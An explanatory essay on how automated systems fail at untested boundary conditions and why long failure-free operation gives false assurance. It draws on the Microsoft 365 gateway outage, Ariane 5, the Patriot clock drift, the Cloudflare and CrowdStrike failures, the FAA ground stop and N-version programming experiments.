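# Untested boundary conditions in automated systems, and why running in production can give false assurance

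## What a boundary condition is, shown by one outage

A boundary condition is a point at or near the limit of what a system's builders designed or assumed it would handle. The limit can be a value, a time, a size, a load, a sequence of events or an environment. Examples include the largest payment a program accepts, 29 February, a full queue, and a flooded road in front of a self-driving car. Automated systems often run well for months and then fail at such a point because neither tests nor ordinary use had reached it. Those months can lead people to trust the system more than the evidence warrants. A failure of Microsoft's email service in November 2026 shows most of this.

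### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a set of subscription office services for organisations, including Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. When a user opens a mailbox, the request first reaches a gateway server, which accepts the connection and passes it to the service behind. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on these servers. The fix had passed load tests, in which engineers send artificial traffic to a system to see whether it keeps up. Microsoft used a staged release, installing the fix on a small share of machines first and on the rest over several weeks. Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's executive vice president for Copilot, agents and platform, wrote in a statement that no issues came up during the rollout (ITPro, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without affecting customers.

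It still contained a defect. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out. Microsoft keeps two independent gateway systems so that one can take over from the other, and an automatic failover moved the Teams traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new software version, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. (Microsoft first attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue from the day before, then corrected this in its final report.) If 14% of the servers are missing, each of the others carries about 16% more than its usual share (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16), and the Teams traffic came on top of that. The gateway still handled the load for about 15 hours.

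At 16:20 UTC, with North American traffic near its daily peak, servers began to stop responding. Traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect under the extra load and stopped too. This kind of failure is called a cascade because it spreads as each failed part shifts its load onto the rest. When North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and the failure spread there too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units so that a failure in one stays there, but these divisions did not hold because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue". iTnews noted that Lamanna did not describe the issue.

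Most users could not reach their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. It affected more than 70 countries and hundreds of British hospitals and medical practices, some of which cancelled operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

### Lock contention, and why the load tests missed it

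A program that runs many tasks at once uses locks to keep two tasks from changing the same data at the same time. A task takes the lock, works on the shared data and releases the lock, and any other task that needs the data has to wait. Lock contention occurs when many tasks are waiting for the same lock. Meanwhile, every unfinished request occupies memory, and a task that keeps checking whether the lock is free uses processor time without making progress. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that contention inside an internal Windows process exhausted both processor and memory on the gateway servers.

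The contention was unexpectedly worse on newer machines with more processor cores. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose that each request needs 100 microseconds of ordinary work and another 10 microseconds holding one shared lock. Only one task can hold the lock at a time, so the machine can never finish more than 100,000 requests per second, however many cores it has. A machine with 8 cores reaches its processing limit before that, at about 73,000 requests per second (8 divided by 110 microseconds). A tester who drives it to its maximum finds a busy processor and only modest waiting at the lock. A machine with 64 cores has enough processing power for about 580,000 requests per second, so the lock becomes the limit, and requests beyond 100,000 per second have to wait for it.

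Microsoft's labs had tested mostly on the weaker machines. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes the company's statement, in which Microsoft also attributes the miss to the mix of traffic in its labs. Testing on weaker hardware is cautious for many defects, because a fast machine should cope with whatever a slow one can. With this defect, however, the faster machines could fail where the slower ones coped.

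### Why the usual repair tools did not help

Engineers first had to find out what to undo. In an early public statement, Microsoft attributed the outage to a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change. According to the timeline in El Cronista (2026), the company did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic.

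Even with the cause known, the standard tools for undoing a change were of little use. Rollback restores the previous version of the software. "Flighting", Microsoft's word for releasing a change to limited groups, lets engineers halt it before it reaches everyone. A feature flag turns a piece of code off without a new installation. Lamanna wrote that none of these could quickly reverse the July change because it was so old. Age probably matters for rollback because the version before July lacks every change made since, some of which may depend on the fix. The version before last week's release, by contrast, is still available, and engineers know that it works with everything around it. Halting a release helps only while part of the fleet lacks the change, and by November all of it had the change. A feature flag helps if engineers kept it after the rollout and know which one to switch off.

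Engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed condition, apply the update, restart it again, and put it back. Servers that returned too early were overloaded by the waiting traffic, so the teams restored them in groups, sometimes more than half of a region at a time. Microsoft's automated recovery did not help because its designers had not planned for so broad a failure. The first part of the fleet had the corrected code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, and the disruption ended at 16:10.

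The outage also came close to another limit, the 24 hours for which Exchange Online kept and retried undelivered messages. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and left a backlog to clear. Microsoft had extended the retry period to 48 hours, and no business messages were permanently lost. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days did expire.

Microsoft has since planned changes, including smaller failure zones and a different response by Teams to failures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

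### Fault, failure and the other terms

Engineers distinguish between a fault and a failure. A fault is a flaw in the system, in this case the faulty code in the July fix. A failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should, such as letting people read their mail, and in this case it happened on 12 November. A latent defect is a flaw that is present in a running system but does nothing until a particular condition occurs. Failure-free operation is a period of use in which nobody observes a failure. Here it lasted more than three months, with the same flaw installed around the world.

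Lamanna told an internal review that the gateway had had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to a memo that Reuters saw and that Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* describes. The remark is about the gateway rather than the July defect, but it suggests that people had seen the gateway fail many times in ways they could tolerate.

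Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names reduced capacity, Teams traffic and the North American peak on 12 November as the three triggers, and describes the combination as "within normal operating parameters". On that account, the gateway should have had room to spare. But since the July fix, the defect had lowered the servers' real limit below the one Microsoft assumed, until ordinary operations could reach it. This made the peak a boundary condition. Nobody knew, because finding the real limit would have taken a test or an accident.

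An edge case occurs at one limit, while a corner case, such as this outage, occurs at several limits at once. Microsoft reported that the loss of 14% of capacity would have done no harm by itself. The Teams traffic had been running through the gateway since the early morning, and North American traffic peaks every working day. Checking these conditions one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong.

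A system's operational profile is how often each kind of condition occurs in actual use. It includes how many requests come from Teams and from Outlook, how often failovers happen, and how many servers are usually down for maintenance. Microsoft's labs used a traffic mix that did not expose the defect. The profile can change from one minute to the next, as it did at 01:07 when Teams traffic arrived.

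Makers of self-driving cars use a related term, the operational design domain, for the stated conditions in which they intend a system to work. For a car these are roads, weather and speeds, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. For other systems they may be kinds of task, or loads. Unlike the profile, the domain doesn't describe how often a condition occurs, so a condition can lie well inside the domain and still occur only once a year. The domain is also only a statement by the makers. For the gateway, that statement was "normal operating parameters", and it had been wrong since July.

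A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is right or wrong, often a table of expected results. An oracle is easy to find for a gateway server, because the server either answers in time or does not, but much harder to find for many automated decisions.

### An invented example: the refund agent

These terms are easier to apply to a small system than to a worldwide fleet of servers. An online shop, for example, could use a software agent to handle refunds. When a customer requests a refund, the agent looks up the order and pays automatically if the amount is at most $500, the purchase is at most 30 days old and the customer has had fewer than three refunds this year. Any other request goes to a person to decide. This is a handover, the moment at which automation passes control or a decision to a person.

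The rule fits into one sentence and has only three numbers in it, yet the agent has a good many more limits than that.

| Kind of limit | Where it lies | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $500.00 against $500.01; two earlier refunds against three | Does the limit apply to one item or to the whole order? Which exchange rate applies to a purchase in euros? Does a partial refund count towards the three? |
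| Time | Day 30 against day 31; 31 December against 1 January | Do the 30 days run from the order or from delivery, and in whose time zone? Is "this year" the calendar year or the last twelve months? |
| Load | The busiest hour after the holidays; the number of cases that staff can decide in a day | What happens to requests that come in faster than the agent, or the staff, can deal with them? |
| Other services | The payment provider, the order database, the record of earlier refunds | What should the agent do when one of these answers late, wrongly or not at all? |

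A refund request for exactly $500, made five days after the purchase by a customer with no earlier refunds, is an edge case. The same request made on day 30 by a customer with two earlier refunds is a corner case, because it still meets all three conditions but is at the limit of each.

Now suppose that the programmer wrote "less than $500" where the shop had decided on "at most $500". The fault is present from the first day, but it causes no failure until a customer who otherwise qualifies asks for exactly $500. If most requests are for $40 shirts returned within a week, that may take months, and the agent's record will be perfect until then.

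The agent's operational design domain includes the three written numbers and conditions the shop probably never wrote down, such as prices in dollars and a working payment provider. The tester also faces the oracle problem. The rule gives the right answer for the $500 request, but a refund of 480 euros has no right answer until somebody at the shop chooses an exchange rate. If the tester makes up a rate, the test only checks whether the agent matches that guess.

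The same questions apply to the gateway and the agent. How does a system go wrong when it reaches one of its limits? Why were three months of clean operation, on servers all over the world, such poor evidence that the July fix was safe? What tests would have exposed the defect in that fix before November, or would catch the wrong comparison in the refund rule before a customer runs into it?

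## How systems break at limits of value, time, size and load

Reaching a limit is often harmless. When a web form rejects a number that is too long, the user types a shorter one. A limit becomes dangerous when a system passes it unnoticed, or when the system's reaction does more damage than the original error. Three well-documented failures show how this happens with a value, a running time and the size of a file. Some arithmetic about load then helps to explain a fourth case, the grounding of US air traffic in November 2026, whose cause the parties still dispute.

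### Value: Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the independent inquiry board.

To steer a rocket, its main computer needs data on which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. On Ariane 5, the computer got this data from the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own small computer. The unit's design, and especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

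One part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. It assumed that the rocket was standing still on the pad, so its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This feature dated back more than ten years to earlier Ariane models, where it let controllers restart sooner if they stopped the countdown in its last seconds. Without it, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window could close in the meantime. The Ariane programme used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

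The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It first stored the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The code relied on horizontal bias staying in that range, which it always did on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. To use invented numbers, if horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and rose in proportion to velocity, it would head for 50,000 on Ariane 5 and pass 32,767 on the way.

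The engineers had analysed the code and found seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. Protecting a conversion takes processor time, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

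The error affected only one number that nobody needed, but the unit's response to it destroyed the rocket. For any error of this kind, the specification required the unit to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor. Ariane 5 carried two units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit reached the same value and shut down about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working spare to switch to. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

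Spare units protect well against random hardware faults. If each unit breaks on one flight in 1,000, and the two break independently, both will break on about one flight in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a design error, because two units running the same software and measuring the same motion will almost certainly fail together. Lions traced the shutdown rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, where switching off a broken unit makes sense. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate and that the alignment function stop at lift-off.

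Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 flight path into a real unit while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The supplier was not required to run this test because the specification did not include the trajectory. The project had first planned to include the real units in simulations of complete flights, but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes, partly because the test signals had limited precision and partly because it believed the units had already passed their own tests. Lions accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had shown that the units would work on Ariane 5.

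### Time: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government work for the US Congress, investigated the failure. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), attributes the failure to a small error in the computer's handling of time that grew the longer the system stayed on.

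The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict a target's position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third. The digits run 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer's registers had room for only 24 bits, so it lost the rest. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second on the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours:

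100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, so a timing error of a third of a second matters. After first detecting a possible Scud, the radar calculated where the missile should appear next and filtered out everything outside that region, called the range gate. The timing error moved the range gate away from the missile. GAO put the shift after 100 hours at 687 metres, which corresponds to a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much. The system lost its target after roughly 20 hours, when the shift reached about 137 metres, or half of the range gate.

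The Army originally designed the Patriot for Europe, to be used against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. Under those conditions the defect hardly mattered. After four hours the clock would be wrong by about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at top speed covers about 9 metres in that time. The Dhahran battery had been running 25 times as long and its target was 2.5 times as fast, which together made the error in position more than 60 times as large.

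Ariane's computer detected its error and shut down, but the Patriot gave no sign of trouble. Its radar searched the wrong place, and the battery never fired.

The Army already knew about the drift because its Patriot Project Office had received Israeli data on 11 February showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this from the data. They thought the Israelis were unusual in running their systems for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

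### Size: Cloudflare's configuration file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many sites that use the network got error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request to a website comes from a person or from an automated program, a "bot". The model's inputs are traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes, a database query wrote the list of features to a file, which Cloudflare's servers around the world then loaded. To save time and limit memory use, the software set aside memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed high enough.

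At 11:05 UTC engineers began a change to the database's permissions that was unrelated to bots. The query selected a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterwards it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, which added duplicates to the list. Two copies of 60 features would still have fitted within the limit. Cloudflare wrote that the number of rows "more than" doubled and that the bad file contained over 200 features, but did not give the exact count.

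The program checked the size of the file but had no way to continue when the check failed, so it stopped and visitors received error pages. Some customers were still on an older version, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Any of those customers who blocked bots by score would have blocked many real people too.

Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, which would normally limit the damage. But the query ran sometimes on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, and each result went to the whole network within minutes. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence. They didn't stop new files from going out until 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30.

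Having a limit of 200 was reasonable, since a program that accepts a list of any length can run out of memory. The weakness was assuming that a file from Cloudflare's own systems would always be valid. The company has since said it will check such files as strictly as it checks user input.

### Load: why waiting times rise so steeply

A 16-bit integer has an exact largest value. Load has no such sharp edge, because a busy system gets slower before it stops. The simplest formula from queueing theory shows how quickly this happens:

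average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Capacity is the number of requests a server can finish per unit of time, and the arrival rate is the number that come in per unit of time. The formula's result includes both waiting and processing time. The formula assumes one server and an unlimited queue, with requests that arrive at random and take random amounts of time to process.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real system. The unit of time is the average time needed to process one request at full capacity. The last column shows the average number of unfinished requests, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time.

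| Situation | Capacity | Arrival rate | Average time in system | Unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| 14% of capacity lost | 0.86 | 0.80 | 16.7 | 13 |
| 14% of capacity lost and 5% more traffic | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50 | 42 |

Losing 14% of capacity more than triples the time. Adding 5% more traffic triples it again, because the time depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, which has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02. If traffic grows by another 2.4%, the gap closes and the queue grows without end. An operator who watches only processor use would see it rise from 80% to 98% and have little idea that the delay had grown tenfold.

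Unfinished requests occupy memory, so a server with room for 30 of them copes easily in the first row and usually in the second, but not in the third. A load problem can then become a size problem, and the server may crash instead of just slowing down. Real services spread their traffic over many servers, so delays usually stay small until the load is closer to capacity, but then the delays rise even more abruptly, which gives operators less warning.

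### Retries, cascades and metastable failure

One common reaction to overload, the retry, makes it worse. A program that gets no answer within a set time, the timeout, sends its request again. This is sensible when a single message has gone missing, but when the server is merely slow, the retry adds work just when the server can least handle it.

Moving traffic away from failed servers can also overload the ones that remain. Suppose that ten servers each run at 85% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine have to run at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, and a cascade begins, as it did in Microsoft's gateway. Ariane's two units also failed one after the other, but this was not a cascade because the first failure added no load to the second unit. Spare servers can prevent a cascade, but more identical units would not have saved the rocket.

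Overload can also outlast its cause. For example, a server with a capacity of 1.00 can handle an arrival rate of 0.80 without trouble. But if a brief surge makes it so slow that every request times out once, each user's program sends two requests instead of one. When the surge ends and demand returns to 0.80, the server still receives 1.60 and falls further behind. Much of its work is wasted on requests that the senders have already given up on. While every program still sends twice, the queue can shrink only if demand falls below 0.50.

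Some systems stay overloaded after the trigger has gone because a feedback loop, such as retries, sustains the overload. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this metastable failure in 2021, and Lexiang Huang and colleagues collected real cases from public incident reports in 2022. Besides repairing the original fault, operators have to break the loop, for instance by temporarily turning users away, stopping retries or adding capacity.

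Cloudflare had a mild version of the problem. Ten minutes after engineers restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts began to overwhelm the dashboard where customers manage their settings, and retries added to the load. This second outage, which had no new fault behind it, lasted from 14:40 to about 15:30, when engineers let the system handle more requests at once. It may not count as a metastable failure in the strict sense, because the backlog might eventually have cleared by itself.

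### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. Its radar data and radio calls travel over an old telecommunications network that L3Harris, a defence contractor, has operated since 2002. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper lines with fibre-optic lines. At many sites, the replacement includes a new device that connects older equipment to the newer network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) makes the device under its Juniper brand.

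On Friday 13 November 2026, an L3Harris technician installed one of these devices at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to an FAA statement in AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*. The agency named two possible sources: El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where similar work had finished about three weeks earlier. Radar and radio connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude.

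An FAA ground stop kept nearly all departing flights in the country on the ground from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reported that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Controllers guided them to land using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, reported more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

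The new equipment withstood the flood. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said old Cisco equipment from 2001 became unreliable, according to *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026). L3Harris blocked traffic from the two sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, according to the Associated Press report *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, carried by WSVN. Technicians had first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. On 13 November the technician again had trouble configuring it, because the main fibre line had an undiscovered fault. Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through", and that this set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line. The flood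 then spread through the network. The device had passed a year of tests before installations began, and officials said that 68 earlier installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. That count is hard to reconcile with the suspicion about Amarillo.

The companies involved describe the cause differently. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded" by the recent move from copper to fibre, and said that it had asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported HPE's reply that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that HPE does not make the router whose software L3Harris wants changed. The manufacturer therefore seems to be Cisco, which has not commented. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri,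 had earlier said that the device was not a router, and that someone had enabled a feature it did not need for this job. The feature was multicasting, which sends the same data to many recipients at once, according to Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*.

Bedford blamed a bad installation, a bad configuration, and a design flaw in the network that appeared only when "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". If the FAA's account is right, the outage was a corner case.

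These explanations contradict each other less than the parties' tone suggests. A device can work exactly as configured and still flood a network if the configuration is wrong for that network, and older routers that cannot handle the flood can reasonably be called incompatible. The parties mainly disagree about who should have prevented it. L3Harris chose and carried out the installation, HPE supplied a device with the feature in it, and the FAA oversaw the work, so each has a reason to stress the others' part. It is also unclear whether the FAA's findings are final. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* described the agency's analysis of the cause as complete, while ABC News, in WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, called it preliminary.

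On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Noire. He also accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, but the company said FAA officials had had access to them since 14 November. Outsiders have not yet examined those logs, so the cause of the flood is much less well established than the flood itself and its effect on the older equipment.

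Bedford also told Congress that a router problem had disrupted the same airspace in 2009 and had led to new safeguards for network changes. Bedford did not think the safeguards had been effective.

### What the failures have in common

In all four cases, the part that reached its limit had worked before, and a change elsewhere pushed it to that limit. Ariane's alignment software worked until engineers put it on a faster rocket. The Patriot's clock had the same error in Europe, where it did little harm. Cloudflare's engineers changed a database, and a program on other machines failed. In the FAA's network, the oldest equipment failed while the newest kept running. Microsoft's outage was different because the July fix itself contained the defect. A team that tests only what it has just changed could in principle have caught Microsoft's defect, but would have had no reason to test the part that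 failed in the other cases.

The people who made those changes often did not know what the limit was. The Ariane unit's specification did not state the limits that its software imposed, and the warning to Patriot crews did not say how many hours the system could safely run. An engineer working on database permissions at Cloudflare had little reason to think about a 200-feature limit in a different program.

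Safeguards also helped spread the damage. Ariane's units shut down so that a spare could take over, the Patriot's range gate filtered out irrelevant radar signals, and Cloudflare's limit capped memory use. According to Bedford, the FAA's flood travelled over a backup line. Each safeguard protected against a problem its designers had foreseen but made things worse when a different one occurred. However, people investigate disasters far more often than near misses, so these cases are weak evidence of how often the same safeguards work. The ground stop was also a safeguard, and although it was expensive, it kept more aircraft from taking off while controllers had unreliable radar and radio.

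## Why tests miss the conditions that later cause the failure

Testers can try a program under only a small sample of the conditions that occur in use. Several rounds of tests may each use a sensible sample and still all miss the same boundary condition. This happened at CrowdStrike, a security company whose update of 19 July 2024 crashed Windows computers around the world.

### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

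CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where reading an invalid memory address can crash the whole machine, not just one program. The company sends out files of detection rules so that the sensor can keep up with new attacks without changes to its code. Each rule has a pattern for each of several fields, and the sensor compares these patterns with values describing activity on the computer. A pattern can be specific, such as a particular name, or a wildcard, which matches anything.

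In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels between Windows programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A wildcard in field 21 was harmless because it matches any value, so the sensor didn't need to read one. A specific pattern in that field would make the sensor look for a 21st value in a list of 20.

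The mismatch got past four checks:

| Check | What it involved | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 12 fixed cases, which engineers chose to represent expected use | Every rule had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | One test rule, run on a variety of operating systems and workloads | The rule matched any possible value |
| First use by customers | Four rule updates between 5 March and 24 April 2024 | No rule used field 21 |
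| Content Validator, a program that checks rules before release | A comparison of the July rules with the definition of their type | Rules and definition agreed on 21 fields |

A rule that matches everything puts a heavy load on the sensor, so it was a good choice for finding problems with speed or memory. But it could not reveal a missing value, because it matches whether or not the value is there. The spring updates then "performed as expected in production" (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291*, 2024) because customers' rules had the same wildcard as the test rules.

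On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed the machine. CrowdStrike did not then release these rules in stages, as it does now. A staged release might have confined the crash to a few customers.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

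CrowdStrike's engineers wrote their rules in a tool built around the definition of the rule type. The validator checked the rules against the same definition, so it could not catch an error in that definition. A second team working from scratch seems like a better check, and in the 1980s some engineers hoped to build very reliable software this way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

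Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

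Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, but those that failed tended to fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California 936 times. By chance alone, they would have had about 0.3 failures in common (323 × 936 / 1,000,000), but the California program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

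Programs written without any copying can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random half of those and nowhere else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were statistically independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

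Knight and Leveson had suspected that boundary conditions would be among the hard parts, and some of the shared faults did involve them. The program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. With perfect precision this makes no difference, but cosines barely change near 0 degrees, so a computer with limited precision can treat two different angles there as equal.

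The experiment drew sharp criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that students working without a prescribed method had produced poor programs, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to allow different designs. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in the critics' own experiments for which figures existed. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part, had also found dependent failures.

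The reply is convincing on the main point, but the objection about size has some merit. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one program they studied and did not claim that voting was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million runs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle through all three, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language did not reliably prevent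 this. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures by two thirds, but the worst trios still failed 419 times, presumably because two of their programs shared a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results on 224 smaller problems, where voting gave less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent.

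The person who writes the tests is one more independent programmer, and can miss the same cases as the others. A tester who forgets that 180 degrees also makes a straight line will not write a test for it. Knight and Leveson made this point in their reply, citing a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

The same problem affects test oracles. Working out the right answers to thousands of test inputs by hand takes a lot of work, so some engineers proposed running two versions of a program and accepting the output whenever they agreed. This catches a mistake that only one version makes but misses any that both make in the same way. Even the reference program in the 1986 experiment could have contained a fault that all 27 students repeated. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, but their method could not have detected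 it.

### What code coverage counts

Many teams measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, which in its simplest form is the percentage of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing. Coverage is useful mainly for finding code that the tests never ran, because tests can run a line without trying the values that make it fail.

In the invented refund agent, the programmer wrote "less than $500" where the shop wanted "at most $500". Tests with a $40 refund and a $600 refund exercise both outcomes of that comparison, so it counts as fully covered. Both tests pass because the fault affects only refunds of exactly $500. Similarly, CrowdStrike's sensor uses the same function to fetch the value of field 21 as it does for the other fields, so tests with specific patterns in other fields would have been enough to mark the function as covered.

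One of Knight and Leveson's students made an even simpler error. A line meant to pass on the coordinates of three points gave the second point the height of the first. Any test that reached the line would count it as covered, yet the fault caused a failure on only 1,297 of the million inputs. At that rate, a program has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.9987²⁰⁰).

### Error handling, and events in an unlucky order

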